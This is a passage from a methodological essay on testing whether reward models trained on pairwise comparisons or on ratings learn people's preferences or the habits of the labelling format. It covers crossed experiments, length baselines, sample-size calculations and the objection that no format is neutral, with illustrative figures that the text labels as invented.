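A reward model has no partworths to compare, but a developer can treat its score as one large partworth. Freeze the model and collect new choices in both formats. Then fit, for each format,

log-odds of choosing A = μ × (score gap) + c₁ × (gap in feature 1) + c₂ × (gap in feature 2) + …

The features might be length, headings, confident tone, factual errors and refusals. The multiplier μ adjusts for scale, as Hauser and colleagues do with surveys, and each c measures how much a feature matters beyond what the score already includes. If the formats differ only in scale, every coefficient in one format is the same multiple of its counterpart in the other. The five features and the score gap give six coefficients per format, so the test above applies with the same threshold.

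Suppose a model trained on comparisons has a multiplier of 1.0 for comparisons and 0.6 for ratings. Length has no extra effect in comparisons, but in ratings each additional 100 words lowers the log-odds by 0.3. Take two responses with a score gap of 1.0, where the higher-scoring one is 200 words longer. People choose it 73% of the time in comparisons. A change of scale alone would predict 65% in ratings, but the rate is 50% because the length effect of -0.6 cancels the 0.6 from the score gap. The weight the model gives to length is therefore right only for comparisons.

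A nonzero coefficient isn't enough to show a format effect, because a model that has learned imperfectly may underrate factual errors by the same amount, relative to scale, in both formats. The developer should choose the features before seeing the results, since the test can't detect a format effect on a feature that nobody listed. The equation for comparisons also needs a constant for the response shown first. The test excludes this constant, as it does the constants for products.

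Ratings have to be converted into choices between responses to the same prompt, because the scores of a model trained on comparisons may not be comparable across prompts. Ranking data should also have their own scale multiplier. Carson and colleagues warn that rankings split into a series of first choices are especially noisy and can't be combined with other data without large corrections for scale.

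### A crossed experiment

The best existing design for collecting the labels comes from law. In *JudgmentBench*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) had 51 lawyers judge AI-written work on 30 legal tasks. The researchers instructed a language model to write excellent, good and intermediate versions. Each lawyer compared versions in pairs on one task and scored them against a detailed rubric on the next, alternating from a randomly chosen starting method. The comparisons favoured the version meant to be better 66.9% of the time, and the rubric scores did so 54.2% of the time.

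The better versions were also usually longer. When Yang and colleagues reversed this in 300 further comparisons, they estimated that about 66% of the lawyers' preference for the better version, above chance, was associated with length. If that share applied to all the comparisons, removing it would leave about 56%, close to the rubric's figure. (The rubric scores may have depended on length too, and a longer legal analysis may really be better.)

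Yang and colleagues didn't train reward models, but suggest fitting one to each kind of label. A developer could do this by assigning annotators at random to compare or rate responses, and training one reward model on each format with the same base model, loss function and number of pairs. The test would use 1,000 new prompts with one pair each, and new annotators would judge every pair in both formats. All the figures in the rest of this example are invented:

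| | Comparisons | Ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Retest agreement (same person) | 80% | 74% |
| Agreement between two people | 68% | 62.5% |
| Upper bound on accuracy for a pooled model | 80% | 75% |
| Accuracy of always picking the longer response | 58% | 56% |
| Accuracy of a model trained with the prompt hidden | 63% | 61% |

The upper bounds come from agreement between people, since the reward models give one score for everybody. Retest agreement serves a different purpose, which is to check whether individuals keep their preferences when the format changes. If a person repeats an answer with probability a₁ in one format and a₂ in the other, and answers independently each time, their answers across the formats can match at most

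(1 + √[(2a₁ − 1)(2a₂ − 1)]) / 2

of the time, which is 77% here. A rate close to 77% would mean that the format hardly changes what people prefer. A rate of 60% would mean that it often does, before anyone trains a reward model. The experiment by Bansal and colleagues lacked this control.

The next table gives three possible results, with the share of the attainable lead in brackets. The last row adds up how much better each model does than the other in its own format:

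| Training format, then test format | Recovery | Format learning | Ambiguous |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparisons, comparisons | 74% (80%) | 74% (80%) | 64% (47%) |
| Comparisons, ratings | 69% (76%) | 58% (32%) | 61% (44%) |
| Ratings, comparisons | 73% (77%) | 60% (33%) | 63% (43%) |
| Ratings, ratings | 70% (80%) | 70% (80%) | 62% (48%) |
| Home advantage | 2 points | 26 points | 2 points |

In the recovery column, both models keep nearly all of their lead when tested in the other format and clearly beat the two baselines. In the format-learning column, each model does just as well in its own format, so an ordinary holdout test would give the same result for both columns. But in the other format, each model loses more than half of its lead and does no better than a model that never sees the prompt.

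The ambiguous models also transfer well but are hardly more accurate than the model with the prompt hidden. They may have learned real qualities or a shortcut that works in both formats. To find out which, the developer could test them on pairs of equal length, or rewrite responses so that the better one is shorter, as Yang and colleagues did. A real experiment may well produce a home advantage of around 10 points, which would suggest that the model learned both preferences and format. The test of features described above could then help show what the format added.

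Developers need to calculate the baselines on their own data because the relationship between length and preference varies. It was weak in *Preference learning in shades of gray*, unlike in the legal comparisons. Another useful baseline is a model given only part of each response. *Shallow Preference Signals* (2025) found that reward models trained on responses cut to 40 or 50% of their length scored almost as well on RewardBench as models trained on full responses. The quality of a response may often be clear early, or the benchmark may not require a model to read the rest.

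### How many pairs are enough?

For 1,000 independent pairs and an accuracy of 70%, the 95% margin of error is

1.96 × √(0.7 × 0.3 / 1,000) = 2.8 points

Pairs are seldom independent. If a reward model misunderstands a prompt, it will probably get several of that prompt's pairs wrong, and an annotator with unusual tastes will contradict it again and again. Suppose the 1,000 pairs come from 250 prompts with four pairs each, and 20 annotators judge 50 pairs each. Suppose also that the model's successes have a correlation of 0.3 between pairs with the same prompt and 0.02 between pairs with the same annotator. The variance of the measured accuracy is then larger by a factor of about

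1 + (4 − 1) × 0.3 + (50 − 1) × 0.02 = 2.9

The margin of error grows to 4.8 points, the same as with only about 350 independent pairs. The tiny correlation within annotators widens the margin as much as the larger one within prompts, because each annotator judges so many pairs. Resampling whole prompts and whole annotators, instead of single pairs, gives a realistic margin.

Modrzejewski and Radzikowski found that reward models trained with the same settings but different random starting points ordered 15 to 19% of within-prompt pairs differently. They trained each version five times and included the variation between runs in their margins of error. A developer who trains only one model per format could mistake this variation for a format effect.

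The home advantage is easier to estimate than the share of the attainable lead. If two people agree on 62.5% of 1,000 rated pairs, the upper bound on accuracy could be from 72 to 78% because of sampling error. A model with 70% accuracy could then have achieved between 72 and 92% of the attainable lead. The home advantage doesn't depend on this upper bound because it compares two models on the same labels. If the models pick different responses in 20% of 1,000 independent pairs, the margin of error for the home advantage is about 4 points.

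With that margin, a home advantage of 2 points isn't distinguishable from zero, but it could also be as large as 6. Developers should therefore decide beforehand how large a home advantage they would tolerate. If the limit is 5 points, the recovery result above would fail with 1,000 pairs. With 4,000 pairs, the margin would shrink to 2 points and the same result would pass.

### What each design can rule out

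The tests below are ordered roughly from least to most demanding. A good result on one is evidence against the explanation in the second column of its row, but doesn't necessarily rule out the explanations in the rows above. For example, a test in a new format that reuses old annotators can't show that the model predicts new people's choices.

| Held-out test | Explanation it can rule out | Cost | Main weakness |
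|---|---|---|---|
| Random pairs | The model memorised individual training pairs | No new labels | Prompts, people and format are all familiar |
| New annotators | It learned particular people's tastes | Labels from people left out of training | They follow the same instructions and use the same layout |
| New format | It learned habits specific to one format | A second set of labels, plus repeats | Shortcuts common to both formats survive |
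| After a delay | It learned a passing mood or a routine from the session | Contacting people again | People drop out, and some really change their minds |
| Consequential choice | It learned answers people give when nothing depends on them | Payments, or a product people must use | Usually small, and still artificial |
| Live use | Its predictions fail in the actual product | Access to users and a controlled experiment | Behaviour may not reflect what people want |

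Carson and colleagues think the most rigorous test is to predict choices of a new product and then follow those choices over time. The equivalent for a reward model would be to predict how users respond to a new version of an AI system and check again after they have got used to it. This gives the best evidence about that product, but a live test changes the format, the stakes, the people and the requests all at once, so when a prediction fails, the developer can't tell why.

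The crossed experiment better separates preferences from format because annotators are assigned at random and only the format needs to change. Adding a delay for some of the annotators would take little extra work. A test that only rewords the prompt for the reward model, like Zhou and Li's check for consistent rankings, takes much less work but can't replace the crossed experiment, because a model could rank responses consistently under every paraphrase and still have learned its annotators' format.

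In the legal study, lawyers took a median of 1.92 minutes to compare a pair of responses and 4.73 minutes to score one response with a rubric. Judging 1,000 pairs once in each format would therefore take about 190 hours, since each pair needs two scores. Yang and colleagues valued their annotators' time at an average of about $200 an hour, so this would cost about $38,000. Judging ordinary chat responses on a simple rating scale would cost far less. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest repeating only a small subset of items, though nobody yet knows how small it can be.

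### If no format is neutral

The crossed experiment assumes that there is a V, which is what people value regardless of how they are asked. Ghafouri and colleagues argue that people often construct their preferences as they answer contested questions. If so, V may not exist, and ratings and comparisons would produce different preferences. A large home advantage would then show that the formats differ, but not that either model is wrong.

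Campbell and Fiske anticipated part of this when they wrote that whether something counts as trait or method depends on the tester's purpose. Acquiescence, the tendency to agree with every statement, distorts the results of an attitude survey, but a researcher studying acquiescence wants to measure it. Marsh and colleagues go further and give both dimensions of the matrix equal standing. In their example, the "methods" are school subjects, so when a student enjoys biology but not physics, the difference is real rather than a measurement error.

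If the objection is right, a developer has to name the setting in which the reward model's predictions should hold. For example, people might ask their own question on a phone, see a single answer and decide whether to act on it. Results from the two training formats then no longer have to match each other. Instead, the developer uses the test of equality up to scale to compare each format with the named setting and see which better predicts what happens there.

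The measurements also change when people see only one answer, because they no longer choose between two. The system could write two answers to each request and show one at random. Suppose it does this for 4,000 requests, and the comparison-trained and rating-trained models favour different answers in 1,200 of them. Only those 1,200 can be used to tell which model is better. If people act on 58% of the answers that the rating-trained model favours and 51% of those that the comparison-trained model favours, the difference is 7 points, with a margin of error of about 6. Ratings would then be the better training format for this product, even if the comparison-trained model had done better on every holdout test. The developer would still need evidence that people act more often on better answers, since people also act on bad advice.

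A result from one named setting may not apply to others. A model that passes a test on phones would need another test before a developer used it to judge long reports. A model that predicts well across several formats needs fewer such tests. The crossed experiment is therefore still worth running for someone who accepts the objection, because it shows how far a preference extends, even though it can't show which format is right.

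Accepting the objection doesn't justify keeping every format effect. Few people would defend a preference for whichever answer appears first, and that preference can't help predict what someone does with a single answer on a phone. Naming the setting gives the developer a reason to remove the order effect and to keep effects that also influence people in that setting.
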